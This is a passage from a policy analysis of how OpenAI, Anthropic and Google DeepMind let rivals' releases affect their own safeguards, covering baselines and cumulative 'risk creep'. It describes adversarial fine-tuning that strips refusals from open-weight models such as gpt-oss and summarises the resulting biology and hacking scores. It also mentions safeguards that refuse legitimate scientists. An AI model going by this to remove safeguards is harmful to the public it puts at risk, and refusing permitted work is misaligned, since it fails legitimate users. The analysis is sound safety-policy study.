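The best-known evidence that filtering lasts longer is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data without texts about biological threats. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on such texts. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (fragments of words). *Deep Ignorance* reports that earlier methods that act on a finished model had struggled to withstand more than a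 few dozen steps. Filtering did no noticeable damage to the models' other abilities.

This is encouraging but falls short of what a company would need for section 4.3. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. The models were small by current standards, and the tests measured knowledge related to biological threats rather than the ability to help someone make a weapon. Filtering is also likely to work less well for cyberattacks, because finding and exploiting software flaws draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. An attacker with a larger budget could also continue past 10,000 steps.

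OpenAI regards any single test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model. A safeguard that looks stronger than the rival's at launch could therefore be no stronger than the rival's a year later.

Filtering also makes section 4.3 less relevant. If the filtered model still lacks the dangerous capability after adversarial fine-tuning, it is below the High threshold and OpenAI can publish it without an adjustment. If fine-tuning restores the capability, the model is High and the filter has provided little protection. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025 after concluding that they stayed below High even after adversarial fine-tuning.

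That leaves a narrow case in which section 4.3 could allow an open release. The rival's model must already be open and equally dangerous, and OpenAI's must be above the High threshold but clearly harder to misuse after tampering. A filter that leaves the dangerous capability in place but makes it much harder to recover might qualify. With both models' weights open, OpenAI's security can't be more protective than the rival's, so no open release could pass if every safeguard had to be stronger. OpenAI would have to treat its safeguards as a single package, a reading that the phrase "at a level more protective" allows.

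### Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, had a much narrower exception. Anthropic envisaged loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" where AI itself would help in the defence, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments. A competitor's release of a powerful model would have fallen far short of that description.

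Version 2.0, in October 2024, made the exception much easier to meet. In version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the same clause applies if another frontier developer passes one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, because the extra risk from its models would be small. In return, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate. Anthropic's list of revisions (2026) describes version 2.2, of May 2025, as a minor change to which insiders the security standard covers, so the exception stayed in place.

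Anthropic's clause was looser than OpenAI's in one respect, because it did not require Anthropic's safeguards to remain better than the rival's. The clause itself would not have ruled out an open release alongside a rival's, though Anthropic would have had to argue that its additional contribution to the risk was small. The rival's conduct also had to pose a serious risk to the world, so an ordinary open release by the rival without strong safeguards would not have triggered the clause.

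In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which it has since revised four times. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plan, which Anthropic expects to carry out whatever other developers do, from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

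Competitors' behavior now mainly affects whether Anthropic follows the industry recommendations. Its "competitor-contingent commitments", set out in an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", aim to keep it in line with those recommendations where it can be "confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same".

Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic needed a reason to lower its safeguards, so they stayed in place if it couldn't tell what a rival was doing. Since February 2026, the stricter measures have depended on Anthropic's confidence that others are taking them too. Uncertainty about rivals now leaves it free to do less than it recommends, though its own plan remains as a minimum.

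That minimum matters most for open weights. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's plan includes filters that screen conversations for dangerous content, access controls for trusted users, and a continual search for new ways around the safeguards. Anthropic promises to keep measures at least this robust over time. The filters and access controls need a server that Anthropic controls, so it couldn't publish the weights of such a model and still carry out its plan, whatever a rival had released.

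The policy also fixes a baseline for novel weapons. Anthropic asks whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists, where "otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release in 2026 therefore doesn't affect whether Anthropic's model crosses the threshold.

Anthropic may still compare its models with rivals' in its new Risk Reports, which explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these reports as covering both overall and marginal risk and appearing every three to six months. If Anthropic argued that a model adds little to an already high risk, a reviewer should be able to find both the added risk and the overall risk in the report. Anthropic has also clarified that it remains free to pause development even when the policy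 doesn't require it.

People close to the policy disagree about how much changed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite says the policy had always flagged that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The employee also accepts that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the post cited an earlier essay that described such policies as commitments to have mitigations in place when a model reaches a given capability, and to delay if necessary. One commenter thought it would be odd to read that as a promise to delay only if others did too, though the essay also discussed the problem of responsible developers following rules that others ignored.

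### Google DeepMind's security levels

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further mitigation. For models that reach them, Google recommends a level of security against weight theft, using a scale from the research institute RAND that runs from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states. Google can adjust the recommended security level based on factors that include the security of similar public models and the benefits of releasing weights openly.

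The comparison with similar models makes sense for security. Protecting weights keeps a thief from getting a capability he couldn't get otherwise, so if he can download an equivalent model for free, expensive protection for Google's weights achieves very little. The argument is weaker when the "similar" models are available only through a hosted service, because stealing Google's weights would also let him avoid the service's monitoring.

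The benefits of open release are a different kind of justification, because they show why publishing a model would be worthwhile but not whether it would be safe. A powerful model with no public equivalent might benefit researchers more than one that matches what they already have, so benefits alone would support the first open release of a dangerous capability at least as strongly as the second. This justification is useful to Google, which publishes the weights of its Gemma models but keeps its main Gemini models on its own servers. A reviewer should ask Google for a separate account of the risk and for how it weighed that risk against the benefits.

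The clause covers only security. Google considers safeguards against misuse separately, so a lower security level does not by itself clear a dangerous model for publication. But publishing the weights also removes most safeguards against misuse, so the two decisions can't really be separate for an open release. Google would have to show both that theft no longer matters and that the risk from misuse of the downloaded, altered model is acceptable.

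Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April, and it was still the latest version on Google's list in July 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, reports that version 3.1 raised the recommended security for misuse risks to a new "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. An open release therefore departs further from the recommendation than it did in 2025. The analysis also notes that Google restructured the risk management section, so a reviewer should check the adjustment grounds in the new text before relying on the 2025 wording. It criticises the framework for still depending on internal judgement with little external accountability. That criticism applies especially to a ground like "benefits", which outsiders cannot measure against a fixed standard.

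### The companies' reasons and the objections to the wording

OpenAI justifies section 4.3 by arguing that a rival's careless release could make severe harm more likely whatever OpenAI does, which would limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. Safeguards have drawbacks, such as refusing legitimate scientists, that are harder to justify when the safeguards prevent less harm. This is a good argument for relaxing an over-cautious filter on a hosted model. It is a weaker argument for publishing weights, because OpenAI could tighten the filter again after seeing the effects, but it couldn't take back published weights.

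Anthropic writes that its earlier policy committed it to reducing its own risk to acceptable levels regardless of what others did, when what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument may justify continuing to train and sell models when others do, but it doesn't similarly justify publishing weights, since a company that keeps its weights private can stay at the frontier and continue its research. Google made a related point in the February 2025 version of its framework, that one company's mitigations protect society effectively only if the others provide similar protection.

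*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed critique of version 2, calls the marginal-risk section "good" and argues that a promise to announce weaker safeguards and share evidence is better than no promise. It also suggests that the section could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. But it expresses little trust that OpenAI will remain more protective than its rival, and predicts that the company will do whatever its leaders want, regardless of what the advisory group says.

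The critique's complaints about other parts of the framework also apply to section 4.3. It argues that the High safeguard standard, "sufficiently minimize the risk", is so vague that it could describe the right answer at any level of danger. If so, OpenAI has no precise standard for judging that a rival's safeguards are less than "comparable". The critique also asks whether the biological threshold means enabling 0.01 per cent of novices to create a threat or all of them. Two models could both be High under that definition but differ greatly in how many people they would help, so the release of one would be a poor reason to weaken safeguards on the other.

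According to the critique, OpenAI also ignored its earlier promise to test versions of its models fine-tuned for misuse. Version 2 again calls for fine-tuning tests before an open release. The case for a "more protective" open model depends on those tests, so a reviewer should ask to see the results and the amount of training used.

### Whether anyone has used a clause, and OpenAI's rewrite

No company appears to have publicly invoked an adjustment clause. Anthropic explains its 2026 policy by describing a situation in which one developer pauses while others continue with weak mitigations, but adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". OpenAI has not announced an adjustment under section 4.3, and since the summer of 2026 it has described its safeguards as getting stricter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) cites pauses in internal training and the decision to hold back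 a model called GPT-6.1 Astra until it meets the company's safety standards. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's account of press reports.

The lack of announcements is only modest evidence that nobody has relied on a rival's weaker safeguards. OpenAI promises a public statement only for adjustments under section 4.3, and it can take competitors into account under section 4.2 without making a statement.

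OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave as reasons the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", combining monitoring, alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and security throughout training. The announcement does not mention competitors' models or marginal risk. The Next Web reports that OpenAI plans to involve outside organisations in the revision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes most of the existing framework as dating back to 2023, but OpenAI added Section 4.3 in 2025.

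OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its framework by early December 2026, so it can still rely on the 2025 wording of section 4.3. It has also continued to use the existing thresholds. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. However, on 1 September 2026 it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical cybersecurity threshold under the existing framework and required stronger safeguards.

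It is also unclear who would do the confirming if OpenAI invoked the section now. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It has no clause about lowering safeguards because of a rival. If a model's residual risk exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy it without further mitigation, and it chooses mitigations with the model's "release and distribution strategy" in mind. A rival's model could still affect the risk analysis, which may draw on market analyses and "insights from other deployed models". But even if OpenAI had met every condition in section 4.3 of the first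 document, it would have to justify the risk of its own release as acceptable.

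## Choosing the baseline, and what happens when it moves

A company that wants to publish a model's weights can truthfully report that the model adds a lot of risk or almost none, depending on the baseline. For example, the model may help a novice far more than the tools of 2021 did, but no more than a rival's model that anyone can already download. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper on developers' safety policies, sorts baselines into two groups. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper notes that developers don't consistently specify which one they use.

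### Five possible baselines

A decision about open weights needs a finer division, because it matters whether the rival's model is a download or a service.

| Baseline | Good for | Main weakness when the decision is about open weights |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Measuring everything AI has added to a danger, whoever built it | Becomes harder to recreate as AI enters ordinary tools |
| A fixed past date | Comparing releases from different years on one scale | Leaves out later changes in defences and in rivals' models |
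| The developer's previous model | Finding out what a new version changes | Lets a long run of small increases pass |
| A rival's hosted model | Judging what people can get today through a service | The rival can withdraw the model or tighten its safeguards |
| A rival's open-weight model | Judging what an attacker can already download | Rises with each stronger release and never falls |

Some researchers who quantify AI risk use a world without AI as their baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes estimating each part of an attack scenario first without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then with them. The difference is the marginal risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for cyberattacks ranging from phishing to espionage, and assumes in the second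 estimate that every attacker makes full use of AI.

Marginal risk measured against a no-AI baseline includes all the risk that AI has added, even the part that comes from rivals' models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* treats loss of control over an AI system as having no baseline. Nobody can lose control of an AI system in a world without one, so the marginal risk equals the absolute risk. A developer who used a rival's model as the baseline could report a much smaller marginal risk for the same danger.

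A no-AI baseline is hard to test in practice because a control group recruited today has probably used chatbots for years, and many search engines now put AI-written answers above the links. A fixed-date baseline has a milder form of the same problem, and the choice of date matters. OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so it is close to a no-AI baseline. Anthropic's current baseline for novel weapons includes the best AI models of 2023, so help that those models could already give does not count as risk added by a new model.

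A developer's own previous model is the natural baseline for an update. Williams and colleagues cite the British AI Security Institute's evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model, against the earlier version. This comparison shows whether the developer's old safety assessment still holds. The old assessment usually doesn't hold for open release, even if the model is identical. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says a change in release mode should trigger new tests, and OpenAI lists releasing weights as a change in deployment that can make an earlier report inapplicable.

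After a company publishes its weights, a rival can still fix or withdraw the hosted model used as the baseline, which may leave those weights as the easiest source of the dangerous help. A rival's open model is a safer baseline in this respect because the rival can't take it back. But any risk that builds up through open releases is permanent for the same reason.

Staged releases make it harder to say when a rival's model becomes part of the baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that GLM-5.3 went first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group and an API, and that the full weights followed only after safety evaluations. A company wanting to cite GLM-5.3 in support of its own open release should have waited until the full weights were out.

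### Several baselines in one framework

OpenAI's April 2025 framework uses at least three baselines. The High threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model with the tools of 2021. OpenAI gives the same year as an example in its "net new" test for which dangers to track at all, which is similar to Meta's. For AI that speeds up AI research, a model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a highly capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. Once a model is High, section 4.3 lets OpenAI compare its safeguards with those on rivals' current models.

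Under OpenAI's framework, a model can be classified as High because it far exceeds the tools of 2021 and still qualify for weaker safeguards because a rival released something similar this year. The 2021 comparison measures how dangerous the capability is, while the comparison with rivals estimates how much harm OpenAI's own safeguards can still prevent. Keeping the two comparisons separate also leaves a record, since OpenAI must first classify the model as High and then explain why it is relaxing the safeguards. A company that includes rivals' models in the baseline for its threshold skips both steps.

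Anthropic did this too. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic's policy at the time judged a model before safeguards by comparing it with a fixed 2023 baseline, then considered rivals' conduct when deciding which safeguards to require.

Some baselines have no fixed date. The cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's framework refers to "existing bottlenecks", Amazon's thresholds to "existing tools" and Microsoft's assessment to "currently available" open-weight models. The meaning of each phrase depends on the day of the assessment, so the same sentence can become more permissive every year without anyone editing it, and comparing versions of the framework would not reveal the change. These phrases also don't exclude the company's own earlier releases. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that it is often unclear whether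 a baseline with current AI systems covers the company's own models or only its competitors'. If the company's own models count, it can raise its baseline by releasing them.

### How small increases add up

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 novices attempt a dangerous laboratory task using only the tools available on a fixed past date, and 200 succeed. Every developer then follows the same rule: it may publish a model's weights if the model raises the number of successes by no more than 5 per cent over the best public model. Each new release goes right up to the limit.

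| Release | Successes out of 1,000 | Increase over the best public model | Increase over the fixed baseline | Within 5 per cent of the best public model? | Within 20 per cent of the fixed baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 5% | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 221 | 5% | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 232 | 5% | 16% | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 243 | 5% | 22% | Yes | No |
| 8 | 295 | 5% | 48% | Yes | No |
| 14 | 396 | 5% | 98% | Yes | No |

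After fourteen releases, the number of successes has nearly doubled (1.05^14 ≈ 1.98), although every release passed. If the developers had instead capped the increase over the fixed baseline at 20 per cent, the fourth release would have failed.

Seven developers each publishing two models a year would reach the fourteenth release in a year. A stricter rule only delays the result. If each release could add at most 2.5 per cent, successes could still nearly double after 28 releases.

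The developers might not notice the increases. Suppose they ran an uplift study with 1,000 people in each group. Even if both groups had equally helpful models, chance would typically produce a gap of about 18 successes. The first release adds only 10, so the study would usually miss it, and the developer could honestly report no significant uplift. The fourth release would produce 43 more successes than the fixed baseline, which the study would probably detect. A smaller study would miss larger increases. A company that tests only against the latest public model could therefore exceed its own 5 per cent limit without knowing it.

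### How the failures would show in practice

The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of accumulation "risk creep". Several models may each add too little to cross a threshold for "net new" risk, but together increase the risk significantly. The forum, an industry body, published this warning in June 2025, when its members were the same six companies in whose frameworks Williams and colleagues found comparisons with competitors.

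Williams and colleagues call the same process a "boiling frog" effect, in which each company reasonably judges its own contribution to be small and nobody notices the total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, citing Alaga and Chen's *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (2025), adds that the lack of a shared baseline could worsen the effect and create a false sense of safety. It lists accumulation across the industry as an unsolved problem, but one of implementation rather than scientific understanding.

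Risk creep would look like a series of releases that are each reported to add little uplift, while scores on the same dangerous-capability test keep rising. A reviewer can look for it by collecting a test's results across several releases and companies. This only works if the test stays the same, so a developer that replaces its tests with each release should run the old tests at least once on the new model.

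A single careless release can also change the baseline for everyone. Williams and colleagues warn that comparing with competitors lets the least responsible developer set the standard, and that others may quickly lower their safeguards to keep up. That developer need not have made any safety commitments. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel observe in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that a model one company considers too dangerous to open "can be freely published by another with minimal evaluation". They also criticise Meta for releasing its most advanced open models of the time without a public assessment against its own framework. A rival using those models as its baseline would have had no published account of how dangerous Meta thought they were.

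This failure would show up as several companies citing the same model within a short period, especially one whose developer published no safety assessment. It would be easier to spot than risk creep because the change would be sudden and traceable to a specific model.

Rivals' recklessness also makes a company's own contribution look smaller. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* objects that, under marginal risk, a developer feels responsible only for what it adds to a danger that others are already creating. The post compares this with a biology laboratory so insecure that it has a 1 per cent chance each month of causing a pandemic. One participant in the discussion of the post replied that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. Another disagreed, proposing a case with three developers, each with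 an independent 80 per cent risk.

If each of the three developers has an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the arithmetic supports the second participant. The total risk is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent. Without one of the developers it would be 96 per cent, so each developer's marginal risk is 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. If each developer's chance were 1 per cent, the first participant would be right, because the total would be about 3 per cent and each developer would add about 1 point. Counting rivals in the baseline therefore reduces a company's measured risk most when the situation is most dangerous. The example assumes that the developers' risks are independent, which fits accidents better than misuse, where the same attacker might choose between models.

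Two developers could also justify their releases by citing each other. Company A might publish a model slightly stronger than anything public and defend it as a small increase. Company B could then cite A's model to justify publishing a slightly stronger one, and A could cite B's in turn. Each claim would be true, but neither company would have asked whether the first release was acceptable. The two could also release in the same week, each citing the model it expected from the other. Anthropic's 2024 clause, since replaced, covered cases where a rival was only about to cross a threshold.

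A reviewer can detect circular reliance by following the citations. If company B relies on company A's model, the reviewer should read A's report to see what A relied on. The chain should end in an assessment that doesn't depend on another company's release, such as a test against a fixed-date baseline. If the chain leads back to B, nobody has done that assessment.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival offers some defence against circular citation of safeguards. If both companies kept such a promise, they could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But the promise covers only safeguards, so companies could still cite each other's models to justify raising the level of dangerous capability in public hands.

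### Proposed limits and what they cost

The least demanding proposal is disclosure. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers say whether their baseline is pre-AI or post-AI, be more open about risk factors, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Naming the baseline takes one sentence in a release report and doesn't limit anyone, but without it readers can't tell whether "little added risk" is measured against the tools of 2021 or a rival's latest model.

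Companies could also give public notice each time they rely on a rival's model, as OpenAI promises to do under section 4.3. Naming the rival with the weakest safeguards would tell malicious users which model to try, so a company could publish only the fact that it relied on a rival and give the details privately to a government evaluator. For an open release, the company would have to give notice before publishing the weights, because later objections can't change anything.

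Fixing the baseline at a past date would prevent the accumulation of risk shown in the table, provided developers also limit how far risk can rise above that baseline. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that fixed standards are clear and consistent, but objects that they could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that they may be unsustainable without industry-wide or international standards. It also objects that fixed standards ignore changes in the threats themselves, some of which are unrelated to AI.

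The strongest objection to a fixed baseline is that it goes out of date. A developer that withholds a model because it exceeds the tools of 2021 may prevent very little harm if people can already download an equally capable one. Defences change too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes that the threshold for release should depend partly on society's resilience, which includes digital literacy, cybersecurity and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The same model could then be too dangerous to release in one year and acceptable a few years later. Resilience can also fall behind, in which case a fixed baseline would understate the danger.

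This is a good argument against letting a fixed baseline settle the decision alone, but a weaker one against measuring risk from it. A developer can report how far its model exceeds the tools of 2021, then explain separately what has changed and why that justifies release. Readers can then judge the explanation, which would be hidden if the developer had moved the baseline instead. A fixed baseline does become less informative over time, because once every leading model is far above the tools of 2021, the comparison no longer shows which new model is riskier. Moving the date forward every few years would restore that detail, but it would also let risk accumulate again, in larger and less frequent steps.

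A cumulative cap, like the 20 per cent limit in the example, deals with accumulation directly, but its main problem is fairness between developers. In the table, the first three releases use up about 16 of the 20 points, so the fourth developer fails although its model adds no more than the others did. Developers would have a reason to publish before their rivals used up the allowance, much as a shared fishing quota encourages boats to rush out early in the season. Developers outside the agreement could also use it up. Somebody would also have to choose the figure, and the evidence linking test success to actual attacks is too thin to show that 20 per cent is safer than 10 or 30.

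*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, co-written by Z.AI, which is on the Seoul list as Zhipu.ai and publishes open-weight models itself, proposes something less strict. Developers would periodically review whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the appropriate threshold for release, and thresholds for open weights might start lower than those for hosted models. But the document's scale of precautions depends on a moving baseline, because it asks only for lighter measures when a model is well below the closed frontier. In the invented example, a model that helps 295 novices would be well below the frontier once the leading model helped 396, although it is 48 per cent above the original baseline. The document's fixed "red lines", which mark unacceptable outcomes, would have to catch such a model.

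A company judging its own marginal risk has an interest in the answer, so outside checks would help. An independent evaluator could confirm the choice of baseline, repeat the comparison and follow the chain of citations. Özcan and colleagues note that without transparency and common standards, nobody can verify whether a company has implemented its framework. These checks would take time, since a fair comparison of two open models includes fine-tuning both, and would require access to the safeguards around a rival's hosted model.

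An agreed industry baseline would end the confusion over which comparison each company has made. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards "as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information about their safeguards, publicly or privately, to make that possible. Sharing this information would make comparisons more accurate, but the commitment would do little to stop risk creep, because the ecosystem baseline falls whenever a developer weakens its safeguards, and other developers could then weaken theirs to match. The forum's members could avoid this by agreeing to fix the baseline at a particular date, but the agreement wouldn't bind non-members whose open models they might want to cite.

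Williams and colleagues described their October 2025 brief as the first in a series. Later briefs were to cover how industry and governments could limit these problems, but GovAI does not appear to have published them yet.

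## Showing that an equivalent model is already public

A developer that uses a rival's open model as its baseline must still show that the rival's model is about as capable as its own in the dangerous domain, that the rival's safeguards are no stronger, and that people have the same kind of access to it. For an open-weight release, the access condition means that anyone can download the rival's weights. OpenAI published the fullest comparison of this kind when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, but its main justification for the release was that the models fell below its danger threshold.

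### What the developer has to prove

General benchmarks are a poor guide to capability in a dangerous domain. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) scores Meta's Muse Glimmer at 35 on a general index and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B at 38. But when Meta ran both models on six biology and chemistry tests, Muse Glimmer scored higher on five. The widest gap was on ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where Muse Glimmer scored 80.2 per cent and Qwen3.6 27B scored 69.1. If Meta had called the two models equivalent because of their general scores, it would have overstated how much biological help was already available.

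Scores on the same test may not be comparable either. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company rewrote ProtocolQA so that models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and that every model it tested scored below 42 per cent. Meta's much higher figures a year later apparently come from the multiple-choice version. Comparing the two sets of scores directly would suggest that open models had improved enormously.

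Williams and colleagues see a risk that companies will overestimate a rival's capability, since they struggle to assess even their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company judging a rival's model has less evidence, and the rival's model card or press release may contain exaggerated results or results from tests the company cannot match.

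A company may underestimate a rival's safeguards. Rivals keep some safeguards confidential, others may not show in the model's behaviour, and different training methods can give equally good protection. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards, and may be biased in favour of their own and against a competitor's. Cooperation, such as OpenAI and Anthropic's joint work on evaluating models, could reduce these errors.

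Safeguards are easier to compare when both models are open, because their refusals offer little protection. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it stayed about as good at difficult science questions.

A rival's hosted model is not equivalent to downloadable weights, even if the two score the same. Most tests of biological capability use harmless stand-in questions, such as why an ordinary laboratory procedure failed, and a hosted model will usually answer these. The scores therefore don't reflect the refusals and monitoring that an attacker would face on the hosted service but could avoid by downloading the weights and retraining the model.

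An outside reviewer of gpt-oss proposed measuring part of this gap by scoring a closed model's refusals as zero when comparing it with open models. OpenAI declined because it had found that closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions, so the result would show little about how they handle malicious requests. That objection is fair, but it also means that the stand-in tests can't support a claim that a hosted model is an equivalent.

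### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It first found that the larger model, as released, did not reach the High threshold in any of the three areas its framework tracks. OpenAI then asked whether an attacker could bring the model up to High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity by training it further, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

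To answer these questions, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI acted as a technically skilled group of attackers that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then made one version as capable as they could in biology, with access to a web browser, and another as capable as they could at hacking exercises. OpenAI did not publish either version.

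Removing the refusals greatly changed the scores on some tests. On long-form questions about creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it beat the human experts' score of about 20 per cent. A developer that tested only the released version would have concluded from this test that the model was harmless.

In biology, Wallace and colleagues compared their retrained model with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to see how much a browser adds to an open model. For a closed model, they used a version of OpenAI's own o3 trained not to refuse. That version, which was never released to the public, represented the most an attacker could get out of a closed model by tricking it.

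| Biology test | Human experts | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 80% (experts' most common answers) | One point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 54% | Lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long-form questions about biological threats | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
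| TroubleshootingBench, errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (a score only the top fifth reached) | Lower | Clearly better than all three |

The one-point lead over o3 is too small to mean much. The study tested a near-final version of the model, and when OpenAI tested the final version for its model card, o3 came out ahead on that test too. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

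Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available from open models, without substantially advancing the frontier. Their method probably overstates the gain, because they retrained gpt-oss for the biology tests but not the rival models. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen would presumably also have scored higher after the same retraining. A developer trying to show that a rival model is equivalent can accept this error, because a fairer test would only make the rival look stronger.

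The finding is also weaker because the public equivalent was a composite of several models. OpenAI reported that at least one open model scored at or near gpt-oss on most of the tests, but that no open model was consistently better than the others. Kimi K2 matched gpt-oss on one test and DeepSeek came close on another, but none of them matched it on TroubleshootingBench. Someone who already had all three rival models would still have gained something from gpt-oss, at least on the practical laboratory problems that are hardest to look up.

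OpenAI's comparison also changed partway through, when Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out. Until then, the main open rival had been DeepSeek R1-0528. SecureBio had already finished its analysis, so its 3-to-5-point gap is measured only against DeepSeek. In later tests, OpenAI found the two newer models competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. If OpenAI had published a few weeks earlier, it would have had noticeably weaker evidence of equivalence for the same model.

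In cybersecurity the extra training helped very little. The retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking challenges, and no model could break into any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach, which training in hacking did not fix. They estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would risk discovery.

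### Which argument carried the release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Under the Preparedness Framework, this finding about the model's absolute capability was enough to permit the release without any adjustment under section 4.3.

The comparison with open models was an additional check. Wallace and colleagues explain that because OpenAI can't intervene once the weights are public, they gave more weight than in earlier releases to how much a model adds to existing technology. They write that the findings from both checks contributed to the decision. But the comparison with open models covers only biology. In cybersecurity they compared the model only with o3, so findings about available open models could not have justified that part of the release.

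The framework would have allowed OpenAI to publish gpt-oss even if it had been far ahead of every open model, as long as it stayed below High. If the retrained model had reached High, OpenAI could not have relied on the open models' similar scores alone. It would also have had to meet the other conditions in section 4.3.

However, the absolute argument relied partly on a comparison with o3, which scored higher than gpt-oss and which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold and notes that it had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI was using, all except ProtocolQA. In July 2025, weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The retrained gpt-oss was therefore below the threshold by an unknown and possibly small margin.

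Wallace and colleagues advise companies releasing open weights to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, to guard against risk creep. They also expect that, at the current pace, even small open models might eventually reach High.

### What METR reviewed and what OpenAI changed

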